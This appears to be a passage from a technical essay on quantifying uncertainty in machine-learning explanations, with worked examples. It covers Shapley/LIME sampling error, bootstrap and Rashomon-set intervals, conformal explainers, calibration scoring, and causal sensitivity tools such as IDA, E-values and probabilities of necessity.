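An analyst can produce an explanation again and see how much it changes, instead of relying on the model's stated confidence in it. Suppose an explanation of a patient's predicted risk gives her blood pressure a score of 0.11. The score might be 0.09 when the same software runs a second time, 0.13 after a second blood pressure reading, and 0.02 after the hospital retrains the model on other patients. These changes have different causes, so a remedy for one does not reduce the others.

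*Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 92 papers and sorted uncertainty by whether it arises in the data, the model, the explanation method or the person using the explanation. Most of the papers dealt with only one of these sources. Apart from the person's reactions, which are a separate subject, an explanation can vary for four main reasons.

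| Source of variation | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling inside the explanation method | Two runs on the same patient give different scores | More samples, or better-chosen ones |
| Noisy measurements of the inputs | A blood pressure reading is off by 5 units | Repeated or more accurate measurements |
| Finite training data | Other patients from the same hospital would have produced a different model | More training data |
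| Choice among equally accurate models | Two models predict equally well but rely on different features | Data in which those features vary separately, or outside knowledge |

Förster and colleagues also note that none of these remedies works if the chosen type of model cannot represent the real relationship. More data will not help, and the analyst has to choose another type.

The sources of variation that matter depend on the claim. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes auditing a model from using it to learn about the world. An auditor checking how a hospital's model used its inputs can treat the model and inputs as fixed, so only the sampling inside the explanation method matters. A researcher asking which features predict a disease has to consider the training data and other models that would have fitted those data.

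### Sampling error

A common way to estimate Shapley values is to draw random orders of the features, record how much the prediction changes when a feature joins, and average the results. Suppose the contribution of blood pressure has a standard deviation of 0.20 across orders. The average over n orders then has a standard error of

0.20 / √n

With 100 orders, the standard error of blood pressure's average contribution is 0.02. Suppose this average is 0.11, age's is 0.08 with the same standard error, and the two estimates are independent. The difference of 0.03 has a standard error of √(0.02² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.028, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to +0.09. The interval includes zero, so we can't tell from these estimates which feature contributed more.

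With 2,500 orders, each standard error falls to 0.004. If the averages stay the same, the interval for the difference runs from about 0.02 to 0.04, and blood pressure ranks above age. (Software can also use the same orders for both features and average the difference directly, which avoids the assumption of independence.)

Now suppose that retraining the model on other samples of patients moves the blood pressure score between 0.02 and 0.15. Sampling more orders does not reduce this variation, because it only makes the score for one model more precise. If the standard deviation across retrained models is 0.04, the total standard deviation is √(0.04² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.045 with 100 orders and √(0.04² + 0.004²) ≈ 0.040 with 2,500, so 25 times as much computing removes about a tenth of the uncertainty. It is now well supported that this model gave blood pressure more weight than age for this patient,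 but not that blood pressure is the better predictor.

### Intervals for LIME and SHAP

LIME makes many altered copies of the input, called perturbations, and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to the model's outputs, counting perturbations close to the original input more heavily. The fitted weights are the explanation. They change from run to run because LIME draws the perturbations at random.

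Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, introduced BayesLIME, which replaces the ordinary fit with a Bayesian one. It assumes that the model's output for a perturbation z is

f(z) = φ · z + ε

Here φ contains the feature scores and ε is a normally distributed error with variance σ²/π(z), where π(z) is the weight for closeness to the original input. The method starts with a broad probability distribution over φ and updates it with the model's outputs. This gives a distribution for each score, and the middle 95% of that distribution is a credible interval. BayesSHAP can do the same for Shapley values because they are the coefficients of a linear regression fitted to the model's outputs for different sets of features, provided that each set is given the right weight for its size.

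Slack and colleagues also calculate how many more perturbations the method needs for an interval of a chosen width. The approximate result is easy to derive if each perturbation switches each feature on or off with equal probability. The variance of a score is then about 4s²/(π̄N), where N is the number of perturbations, s² is the estimate of σ² and π̄ is the average closeness weight. For a 95% interval of ±W, we need

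N ≈ 4 × 1.96² × s² / (π̄W²)

If s = 0.2, π̄ = 0.5 and W = 0.02, this gives a total of about 3,070 perturbations, so someone who has already run 200 needs about 2,870 more. Halving the width would quadruple the total.

Slack and colleagues checked the intervals against "true" scores, which they obtained by running the same method with 10,000 perturbations. This is a fair test of whether an interval correctly allows for having too few perturbations, but it cannot show whether a weighted sum describes the model well near this input. If the model's output curves, for example, more perturbations narrow the interval around the slope of the best straight line, even if that line fits the curve poorly.

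### Choosing the perturbations

BayesLIME can also choose its perturbations, favouring those for which its predictions of the model's output are most uncertain. According to Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, this rule ignores how close a new perturbation is to the original input, so it can spend effort on distant cases that hardly count in the fit. Their method, EAGLE, starts with 10 random perturbations. It then repeatedly draws 1,000 candidates and runs the model on the 10 with the highest values of

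π(z) × zᵀVz

The matrix V describes the remaining uncertainty about the scores. The first factor is large if z is close to the original input, and the second is large if z tests a combination of features whose effect is still poorly known. Chugh and colleagues prove that choosing the z with the highest value gives the largest expected reduction in uncertainty from the next perturbation.

The study explained 50 predictions from each of six datasets, using 500 perturbations per explanation, and repeated the explanations to see whether the same five features ranked highest each time. It measured the overlap between two runs as the number of features in both top fives divided by the number in either. Two runs that share four of their top five features score 4/6, or 0.67.

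| Dataset | LIME | BayesLIME | EAGLE | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Credit risk | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Telescope signals | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

EAGLE was the most stable method on four datasets and came second on the other two. It also needed 310 to 390 perturbations to reduce the uncertainty as much as BayesLIME did with 500. This comparison favours EAGLE because EAGLE chooses perturbations to reduce that uncertainty. V depends on which perturbations the method chose and how close they were, but not on the model's outputs, so it shrinks just as fast when the weighted sum fits the model badly.

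The saving matters only if the model is slow or expensive to run. On the COMPAS data, an explanation with 500 perturbations took 8.2 seconds with EAGLE, 14.6 with BayesLIME and 0.11 with plain LIME. At that rate, LIME could run roughly 40,000 perturbations in the time EAGLE takes for 500, which would cut LIME's sampling error to about a ninth. Drawing more random perturbations is probably the better choice for a small model on a hospital's own computer, while EAGLE is more attractive for a model with a fee for every request.

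### Noisy measurements

An error in the blood pressure reading matters when somebody takes the explanation to be about the patient, but the explanation can still be right about the model, which received that number. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley value is β(x − μ), so a measurement error with standard deviation τ gives the score a standard deviation of |β|τ. If each unit of blood pressure adds 0.01 to the prediction and τ is 5 units, the score's standard deviation is 0.05. Averaging four independent readings halves this to 0.025. For other models, an analyst can draw a few hundred plausible readings, explain the prediction for each, and report how much the scores vary.

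Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, use a measure that does not require knowing the measurement error. For each case x they consider small random variations x′ and find the largest value of

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

One measure of how much an explanation could vary is the change in the attributions divided by the change in the inputs. The attributions were less stable in regions where cases with different outcomes look alike. For cases in these regions, Zhu and colleagues suggest giving people a nearby case with a different outcome instead of a list of attribution scores, because small changes to the inputs are enough to reach such a case.

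A high value can reflect the model's behavior rather than a fault in the explanation. If the model's output changes sharply at a blood pressure of 90, a faithful explanation has to change sharply there too. Random variation of a fixed size is also a poor guide to the errors of a particular instrument, which may measure temperature almost perfectly and blood pressure badly.

### Retraining on resampled data

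Collecting new training data many times over is rarely possible, so analysts imitate it with a technique called the bootstrap:

1. Draw cases at random from the training data until the new sample is as large as the original. The same case can be drawn more than once, and on average about 37% of the cases are left out.
2. Train a new model on this sample in the same way as the original.
3. Explain the prediction for the same patient.
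4. Repeat this many times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores.

With 100 repetitions, each end of that range depends on only two or three models, so 1,000 repetitions would be better. The analyst should also record each model's prediction. If the patient's predicted risk varies from 20% to 60% across models, some of the variation in the scores comes from differences in the predictions being explained.

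Retraining a large model even 100 times can be too expensive. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, offer a cheaper method for decision trees. A tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, and predicts the share of a leaf's training cases that have the outcome. If n of the N cases in a leaf have diabetes, the prediction is n/N. Adding m imaginary patients whose diagnosis is unknown gives the range

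n/(N + m) to (n + m)/(N + m)

The lower end assumes that none of the imaginary patients has diabetes, and the upper end that all of them do. With two imaginary patients, a leaf where 3 of 5 patients have diabetes gets a range of 0.43 to 0.71. A leaf with 300 of 500 gets 0.598 to 0.602. The tree predicts 0.6 in both cases, but the prediction based on fewer patients is much more fragile.

If a tree's branches stay fixed, each Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaf predictions, so these ranges give a range for each Shapley value. The user chooses only the total number of imaginary patients. An algorithm then places them one at a time, each in the leaf where it moves the score most, to find the lowest and highest possible scores.

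Zhu and colleagues tried this with two imaginary patients on a tree that predicts diabetes. For a 21-year-old woman whom the tree classed as not diabetic, these were the features that most lowered the prediction:

| Feature | Size of the score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose | 0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 |
| Body-mass index | 0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 |
| Age | 0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 |

Glucose and body-mass index clearly rank above age. The ranges for these two overlap, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that either could be the most important. This does not quite follow, as another part of their paper explains. The lowest score for glucose and the highest for body-mass index may require the imaginary patients to be in different leaves, so the two scores may never occur together. Calculating the range of the difference between the scores would show whether either could rank first.

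The ranges are not 95% intervals, because two imaginary patients do not correspond to any probability. To see whether the ranges reflect real instability, Zhu and colleagues retrained each model on 100 bootstrap samples and compared the width of each feature's range with how much its score changed. The rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the features in the same order, was between 0.36 and 0.57 for single trees and between 0.80 and 0.92 for random forests, which average 100 trees. Lower correlations are expected for single trees because retraining can change a tree's branches, which the method keeps fixed. The ranges are therefore useful for finding the less stable scores in a forest. But a rank correlation does not show that the ranges are wide enough, and part of it may only reflect that features a model hardly uses have small scores in every version.

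In another experiment, they simulated 50 features, only five of which affected the outcome, and ranked them by average importance. A feature that affected the outcome ranked above one that didn't 82% of the time with ordinary Shapley values, and 83% of the time with the smallest score in each range. When they calculated the Shapley values on cases left out of each tree's training data, the figure was 85%.

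Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose withholding the explanation when the model's training data includes too few cases like the one in question, and telling the user about that lack of data instead. For a 95-year-old patient at a hospital that has treated only a handful of people over 90, that warning is probably more useful than a list of scores.

### Equally accurate models

Models trained on bootstrap samples show what one training method would have produced from other data. They can miss models that predict just as well but that the method would never produce.

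Consider an outcome y = x₁ + noise, where the noise has variance 1. A second feature, x₂, does not affect y but has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁. Both features have variance 1. A model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights that add up to 1, has an average squared error of

1 + 0.02 × (1 − w₁)²

The best model has w₁ = 1 and an error of 1. A model that uses only x₂ has an error of 1.02, and so does one with weights of 2 and −1. Among models with errors within 2% of the best, the weight of x₁ can therefore be anything from 0 to 2, and the effect of x₂ can be positive, negative or zero. But the two weights always add up to between 0.86 and 1.14. The explanation "these two features together raise the prediction" is therefore true of all these models, but "x₁ raises the prediction" is not.

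Marx and colleagues use this idea to construct an interval with a statistical guarantee. Suppose that, with 95% probability, every model's training error is within ε of its error on the whole population. The best model for the population then has a training error at most 2ε above the lowest one found, because its training error may be too high by up to ε and the lowest training error may be too low by up to ε. The analyst can therefore find the smallest and largest values of a feature's score among all models within that limit, and the interval between them contains the best model's score with at least 95% probability.

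The guarantee does not depend on the data having any particular form, but it makes the intervals very wide. If the analyst can say beforehand which models are plausible, narrower ones are possible. A Bayesian method draws models from the distribution that results from updating this prior belief with the data, and takes the middle 95% of their scores. When drawing from that distribution is too difficult, Marx and colleagues use a conformal method, which sets the width of an interval from errors measured in cases where the right answer is known:

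1. Draw a model from the prior and calculate its feature scores.
2. Use this model to generate outcomes for the real inputs.
3. Train a new model on these outcomes and calculate its scores.
4. Record the distance between the two sets of scores.
5. After 100 repetitions, take the 96th smallest distance as the margin of error around the scores of the model trained on the real data.

The methods were tested on simulated data with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. The test used 100 different true models with 100 cases each, and the intervals were meant to contain the true score 95% of the time.

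| Method | Intervals containing the true score | Average width | Containing the true score when the prior was centred in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting the model 100 times | 51% | 0.25 | (uses no prior) |
| All models below the error limit | 100% | 3.93 | (uses no prior) |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 | 75% |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 | 99% |

Bootstrap refits can agree closely and still share an error, as the refitted models did here. They came from ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so tends to split the weight between two nearly identical features. For example, with true weights of 1 and 0, 100 cases and a penalty of 1, the fitted weights would average about 0.75 and 0.25. Refitting shows how much the weights vary randomly around those averages, but not how far the averages are from the true weights. This error doesn't matter to an auditor, who needs to describe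 the fitted model and can accurately report its weight as 0.75.

The interval from all models below the error limit always contained the true score, but it was too wide to be useful. The Bayesian method failed a quarter of the time when the prior was wrong. This is a serious weakness for neural networks, because nobody has a well-founded prior for their weights. The conformal method did better with a wrong prior, although its guarantee also assumes that models are drawn from the prior.

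On real data, the conformal intervals sometimes supported a clear conclusion. Engine displacement, horsepower and weight were clearly important in a dataset on cars' fuel consumption. In a protein dataset, the intervals were too wide to rank the features, possibly because competing models relied on different ones.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

"Conformal" describes a way of setting a threshold, so the guarantee concerns whatever quantity the researchers applied it to. Marx and colleagues applied it to the score of the true model. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, instead guarantee that the part of an image shown as the explanation is enough for the network to make the same prediction.

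Their method needs a set of images that the network was not trained on, but it does not need anyone to know the correct explanations:

1. For each image, calculate an attribution score for every region. Keep only the regions that score above some threshold, fill in the rest with a neutral value, and check whether the network still predicts the same class.
2. Record the highest threshold at which it does.
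3. Choose a cut-off that 95% of the recorded thresholds reach.
4. For a new image, show every region whose score reaches the cut-off.

The method was applied to FastSHAP, which trains a network to estimate Shapley values quickly, using photographs of ten kinds of animals. With a target success rate of 95%, the regions shown covered 27% of the image on average and led to the original prediction 94.1% of the time. Raising the target to 99% increased the area to 52% and the success rate to 98.0%. Lowering it to 85% reduced the area to 15% and the success rate to 85.4%.

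An explanation can have a success rate near the target without being informative, because showing the network the whole image reproduces its prediction. With KernelSHAP, a slower way to estimate Shapley values, the same procedure succeeded 94.8% of the time but showed 94% of the image on average. The standard deviation of that area, 0.23, is what we would expect if the method showed the entire image in 94% of cases and almost nothing in the others.

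Some of the measured rates also fell far short of the target. For photographs of dogs and cats, a version that selected single pixels by their Gradient SHAP scores reached 78.7% instead of 95%. The test used more than 9,000 images, so chance cannot explain the gap. A likely reason is that showing more of an image can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Suppose the network classifies an image correctly as "dog" from the top 5% of pixels, as "cat" from 10%, and as "dog" again from 50%. The method records the threshold for 5%. If the cut-off then shows 10% of this image, the prediction is wrong, even though the recorded threshold reached the cut-off, as the proof requires. Versions that selected whole regions mostly came closer to the target.

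Even a correct rate is an average over many images from the same source as those used to set the cut-off. It is not the probability that a particular explanation is correct, and it may not hold at another hospital or with another camera. It also doesn't show that the network ignored the rest of the image, since other parts might have been enough for the same prediction. For the husky classifier that relied on snow, a patch of snow would correctly meet the guarantee, because the guarantee concerns the network's prediction rather than the animal.

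### Scoring stated confidence

Claims made with 80% confidence should be true about 80% of the time. This agreement between stated confidence and frequency is called calibration. For intervals, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share that contain the true value, which should be 95% for 95% intervals. Coverage is meaningful only together with width, because an interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true probability but gives no information about it.

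Checking either one requires a true value. Researchers can get it from a simulation, as Marx and colleagues did, or from a much longer run of the same method, as in the evaluation of BayesLIME. For a real model, the most convenient way is to edit the input and see how the prediction changes. Each claim has to be specific enough to score, such as "removing 'never' will lower the probability of contradiction by at least 5 points" rather than "the model relied on the word 'never'". Researchers should record the claims and their confidence in each before running the edits.

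Suppose an explainer, which may be a person, a program or a language model, makes 50 such claims with 90% confidence, and the edits confirm 35. The success rate is 70%, with a standard 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. Since 90% is well outside this interval, the explainer is overconfident. If each claim really had a 90% chance of being right, 35 or fewer successes would occur less than once in 10,000 such tests. Both calculations assume that the claims are independent. Fifty claims about the same sentence provide much less evidence than one claim about each of 50 sentences.

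The Brier score rates stated probabilities against results:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the edit confirms the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For the 50 claims, the score is

(35 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9²) / 50 = 0.25

Someone who said 50% every time, without looking at the explanations, would also have scored 0.25. Saying 70% every time would have scored 0.21. Overconfidence accounts for the difference of 0.04, which equals (0.9 − 0.7)².

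Saying 70% every time is perfectly calibrated here, but it doesn't help anyone decide which claims to trust. Suppose another explainer gives 95% to 25 of the claims and 24 are right, and gives 45% to the other 25 and 11 are right. This explainer is also well calibrated, but its Brier score is better, at 0.14, because it separates the reliable claims from the doubtful ones. A calibration check alone wouldn't show this improvement.

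Claims can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for some kinds of cases. For example, 80% of the claims might concern common kinds of cases and be right 95% of the time, while the other 20% concern rare kinds and are right only 70% of the time. The overall rate is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. A stated confidence of 90% matches that rate but is much too high for the rare cases, which may be those where people most need an explanation. Scoring the two groups separately reveals the difference if there are enough claims about each.

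### Precise answers to the wrong question

Narrowing an interval does not change which quantity is being estimated. In the example by Janzing and colleagues, conditional averaging gave x₁ a score of 1/4 and marginal averaging gave it 1/2. With enough samples, one program could report 0.250 ± 0.001 and another 0.500 ± 0.001, and both would be right. Someone who wants to know what the model relied on needs the marginal score, and taking more samples for the conditional score will not produce it.

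A stable score can also be uninformative. Even if the watermark maps of Clark and colleagues had been identical on every run, they would have been no better as evidence of reliance on the watermark. Comparison with a null model can reveal this problem, which a narrow interval cannot show.

The risk is greatest when readers mistake a feature's score for its causal effect. Marx and colleagues warn that even an explanation of the true data-generating process does not in general have causal implications. In Carriero and colleagues' simulated hospital, training on two million patients instead of 20,000 would narrow the bootstrap interval for insulin's score, and every good model might give insulin a similar score. But the interval would still exclude zero, insulin's true effect on the kidneys in that simulation. To allow for this kind of error, an analyst has to consider how wrong the causal assumptions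 could be.

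## Allowing for doubt about the causal assumptions

Suppose an outcome occurs in 80% of cases that have some factor and in 20% of cases that lack it. With about 1,370 cases of each kind, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 57 to 63 points. If the factor causes the outcome and nothing confounds them, its effect is 60 points. If a common cause produces the whole association, its effect is zero. For example, the records would look the same if half of all people carried a gene that always leads to the outcome, nobody else got the outcome, and the factor were present in 80% of carriers and 20% of other people.

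The interval shows only how far the 60-point difference might move in another sample. It doesn't include doubt about which of the two accounts is true. More data of the same kind would narrow the interval without favouring either account, because both predict rates of 80% and 20%. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two accounts change only if one makes the data more probable than the other does, so somebody who gives the first account a 70% chance should still give it 70% after a million more such cases.

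Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out what such records show without any causal assumptions. Suppose half of all people have the factor, and 80% of them got the outcome, compared with 20% of those without the factor. We don't know what the factor would have done to the people who didn't have it, so if everybody had it, the rate could be anything from 40% to 90%. By the same reasoning, if nobody had it, the rate could be anything from 10% to 60%. The effect could then lie anywhere between −20 and +80 percentage points, however many cases there are.

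### Averaging the accounts

If the first account has a 70% chance and the second 30%, the average effect is

0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 0 = 42 points

Neither account predicts the average, 42. It is still useful to someone who has to act now and wants to prevent as many cases as possible, but it poorly describes what the explainer believes.

Reporting only the average effect can also lead to a bad decision about whether to investigate further. Suppose that removing the factor from 100 people costs as much as preventing 20 cases is worth. Acting immediately gains 42 − 20 = 22 cases on average. Running an experiment first, and acting only if the factor turns out to be a cause, gains 0.7 × (60 − 20) = 28 on average. The experiment is therefore worth up to 6 cases per 100 people. Someone who knew only that "the effect is 42 points" would see no reason to run it, because 42 is well above 20.

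Bayesian averaging over causal graphs extends this calculation to any number of graphs G:

P(effect | data) = Σ<sub>G</sub> P(effect | G, data) × P(G | data)

It has a real advantage over choosing the most probable graph and ignoring the rest, because the result includes the doubt between graphs. But people usually summarise the result with a mean and an interval, which hide its shape. Here the central 95% interval would run from 0 to about 63 points, as if 30 were a reasonable guess, when both accounts rule it out. (A third account, in which a common cause produces half of the association, would allow it, and an explainer who finds that plausible should list it too.)

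The average also doesn't show that the 60 comes from the data and the 70% from the explainer's judgement. If the explainer reports both accounts, with the effect and the weight for each, a reader who knows more about the subject can replace the 70% with another figure.

### Equivalent graphs

Data can rule out some graphs. If A affects B and B affects C, with no other arrows, A and C are correlated but become independent once we hold B fixed. The same is true if both arrows point the other way, or if B causes both A and C. It is not true if A and C both cause B, which makes B a collider. Data with this pattern can therefore rule out the collider, but cannot distinguish between the other three graphs. Graphs that imply the same independences form an equivalence class. They join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between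 them.

Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, proposed reporting every effect that the class allows. Their method, IDA, has three steps:

1. Test which variables remain correlated when others are held fixed, and use the results to find the equivalence class.
2. For each graph in the class, estimate the feature's effect by adjusting for its direct causes in that graph. If the outcome is one of those causes, the effect is zero.
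3. List all the estimates.

In one example, the data don't determine the direction of three arrows. Of the eight possible combinations, only four avoid creating a new collider. The feature X₁ has no direct cause in one of these four graphs, X₂ as its direct cause in two, and X₄ in the other. IDA therefore estimates the effect of X₁ first without adjustment, then adjusting for X₂, and then adjusting for X₄.

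The smallest estimate, ignoring signs, is a lower limit on the size of the effect. Maathuis and colleagues used this limit to choose which of a bacterium's genes to test in the laboratory for an effect on vitamin B₂ production. The limit is often zero. In a simulated example from *Minimal enumeration of all possible total effects in a Markov equivalence class* (2020), the possible effects are 3, 2, 1.8 and 0, so the data do not establish any effect. If an expert could rule out the graphs that give zero, the effect would have to be at least 1.8. *Data-Driven Causal Effect Estimation Based on Graphical Causal Modelling* (2022) likewise notes that knowing the direction of a few arrows can greatly reduce the uncertainty.

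Counting graphs turns the list of possible effects into probabilities only if we assume that every graph is equally likely, and the data cannot correct that assumption. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (2022) gives an example in which one possible effect appears in 6 of 10 graphs, a count that the fast version of IDA discards. With equal weights, that effect has a 60% chance. In the example with X₁, adjusting for X₂ counts twice only because an arrow between X₂ and X₃ could point either way.

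For the factor and the outcome alone, the class contains two graphs. The effect is 60 points if the factor causes the outcome and zero if the outcome causes the factor, and IDA would list both values. If the factor always comes first, as a gene comes before a disease, only 60 remains on the list. That single entry can be as misleading as the interval from 57 to 63, because IDA assumes that there is no hidden common cause, and such a cause could still produce the whole association. According to *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015), the true graph is certain to be in the class only if the method's assumptions hold and the sample is very large.

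### The strength of a hidden confounder

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain an association. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, describe the confounder with two risk ratios. In the simplest case, where people either have the confounder or don't, a is how many times more likely the outcome is for people who have it, and b is how many times more common it is among people with the factor. Such a confounder can multiply the observed risk ratio by at most

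B = ab / (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the size that a and b must reach, if they are equal, for B to match the observed risk ratio RR. Solving for it gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In our example the risk ratio is 80/20 = 4, so the E-value is 4 + √12, or about 7.5. A confounder that made the outcome 7.5 times as likely, and was 7.5 times as common among people with the factor, could explain the whole association. It could not if both ratios were below 7.5, but one can be smaller if the other is larger. For instance, ratios of 5 and 16 would also be enough, though neither ratio can be below 4. Both ratios are measured after adjusting for the variables the analyst has already controlled for.

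A confounder for which both ratios are 7.5 could produce rates of 80% and 20%, but only if everybody with the factor has the confounder, along with about 13% of the others. If only half of those with the factor had it, and both ratios stayed the same, the confounder would produce a risk ratio of about 3 instead of 4.

VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. With 1,370 cases of each kind, the risk ratio could be as low as 3.6, which gives an E-value of 6.6. If the outcome is common and analysts have only an odds ratio, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* advises taking its square root to approximate the risk ratio before calculating the E-value. The odds ratio here is 16, which again gives a risk ratio of 4.

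Two of VanderWeele and Ding's examples show how the E-value differs from statistical significance. Breastfeeding was associated with a lower risk of childhood leukaemia (p < 0.001, E-value 1.8) and of ovarian cancer in the mother (p = 0.006, E-value 3.4). The evidence for an association was therefore stronger for leukaemia, but a weaker confounder could explain that association.

The main criticism of the E-value is that it adds no information to the effect estimate. *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* objects that it rises almost linearly with the estimate, and that there is no general rule for which values are small enough to worry about. Any risk ratio of 4 has an E-value of 7.5, whether the researchers measured every plausible confounder or none. VanderWeele and Ding accept that the E-value must be interpreted in context,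 and that it does not cover measurement error or biased selection.

Critics also disagree about the direction in which the E-value misleads. Some argue that many modest confounders can together be as strong as one very large one, so a high E-value can make a result look more secure than it is. Others reply that hidden confounders often overlap with measured ones, such as age, so adjustment has already removed much of their influence. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, show that both can be right. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether taking certain painkillers was associated with later psychiatric diagnoses. After adjustment for 14 confounders, the risk ratio was 1.15, which they treated as the true value. Without adjustment, it was 1.24, with an E-value of 1.79.

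They could then calculate the actual strength of the 14 confounders together, which gave ratios of 261 for the outcome and at least 9.9 for the painkillers. The ratios are this large because they compare the most extreme combinations of all 14. Both are far above 1.79, yet the confounders had inflated the risk ratio by only 7%. A low E-value can therefore cause needless alarm. A high one, such as 7.5, is also less reassuring than it may seem, because a set of ordinary confounders can reach such ratios.

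In practice, researchers seem to use the E-value mostly for reassurance. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found that few papers with E-values concluded that confounding threatened their results, and that the E-values in those few were similar to the E-values in the rest. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that people misuse E-values, but point out that 52 of the 69 comparison papers without them did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. Reporting an E-value is better than ignoring confounding, but when an analyst can name the likely confounder, putting realistic values of a and b into the formula for B is more informative. VanderWeele and Ding do this for a study in which formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory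 infections as breastfed ones. If smoking by the mother raised the risk of death fourfold and was twice as common among mothers who used formula, B would be 1.6, and a risk ratio of at least 2.4 would remain.

### Whether the factor mattered in one case

Suppose a perfect randomised experiment confirms the first account, with outcome rates of 80% with the factor and 20% without it. The average effect is then 60 percentage points. But an explanation is often about one person who had the factor and got the outcome, and whether she would have avoided that outcome without the factor. Tian and Pearl call the chance of this the probability of necessity.

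People can respond to the factor in four ways. Some get the outcome only with it, some get it either way, some get it only without it, and some never get it. The experiment shows that the first two groups make up 80% of people, and that the second and third make up 20%. Many divisions fit these totals, and these are the two extremes:

| | Only with the factor | Either way | Only without it | Never | Probability of necessity |
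|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The factor never prevents the outcome | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| The factor prevents it as often as possible | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 80/80 = 1 |

The person belongs to one of the first two groups, so the probability of necessity is the first group's share of that 80%. It lies between 0.75 and 1, and a larger experiment would not narrow the range. In general, if p is the rate with the factor and q the rate without it, the limits are

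max(0, p − q) / p and min(p, 1 − q) / p

If the factor can never prevent the outcome, the answer is exactly 0.75. Knowing this requires knowledge of how the factor works, which the experiment does not provide. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even incomplete knowledge of the causal graph can tighten the bounds on such probabilities.

When p is larger than q, the lower limit equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a risk ratio above 2 before they hold someone responsible. If there is no confounding, a ratio above 2 guarantees a probability above one half.

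If the explainer still has only the records, the probability of necessity is between 0.75 and 1 under the first account. It is zero under the second account if the factor affects nobody there. If the explainer gives the first account a 70% probability of being correct, the overall probability of necessity is between 0.7 × 0.75 ≈ 0.53 and 0.7 × 1 = 0.70.

These limits apply to people who were given the factor at random, as in the experiment. People who choose it may be different, and an experiment alone sets no limits for them. Combining the experiment's results with records of what people chose can help, as Tian and Pearl show with invented figures for a drug. In their experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it. Among patients who decided for themselves, half took the drug. Of those who took it, 2 in 1,000 died, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who didn't.

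The drug caused every death among the patients who chose it. The experiment shows that 1.4% of all patients would die without the drug, and the non-users who died already make up 1.4% of all patients (half of 28 in 1,000). So nobody who chose the drug would have died without it. The experiment alone seems to suggest that the drug was necessary for only 1 − 14/16 = 12.5% of the deaths among users.

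### Rerunning the model

None of this is needed when the question is about a fixed model. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of comments that contain some word and 20% of those that don't. A tester can delete the word from one flagged comment and rerun the classifier. The probability of necessity for that comment is 1 if the flag disappears and 0 if it remains.

An explanation is again open to doubt when it describes a change in the world. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, explain image classifiers through concepts such as age, grey hair and glasses. One of their classifiers predicts whether a person in a photograph is young. To find out whether it would have classified a young woman as old if she had been old, they need an altered photograph. They can run the classifier on any photograph they generate, but they first have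 to decide whether an older version of her would have grey hair or glasses. They use a causal model of the concepts to estimate how probable each of these features is.

They calculated each answer with one fully specified model, then with every model that fits both the data and their causal graph, and finally as if no concept affected another.

| Question | Chosen model | All models that fit | No arrows between concepts |
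|---|---|---|---|
| Would the classifier have judged this woman old if she had been old? | 0.121 | 0.121 to 0.138 | 0 |
| The same question for all young people it judged young | 0.972 | 0.970 to 0.973 | 0.966 |
| Would it have judged young women without makeup attractive if they had worn makeup? (Only those it judged unattractive) | 0.410 | 0.401 to 0.442 | 0.353 |

The ranges are narrow, but they hold only if the graph is correct. A language model helped choose the direction of the arrows, and Bjøru and colleagues treated age and gender as independent although the two are correlated in the photographs. In every row, removing the arrows between concepts gives an answer outside the range. The choice of graph can therefore matter more than all the uncertainty the range covers.

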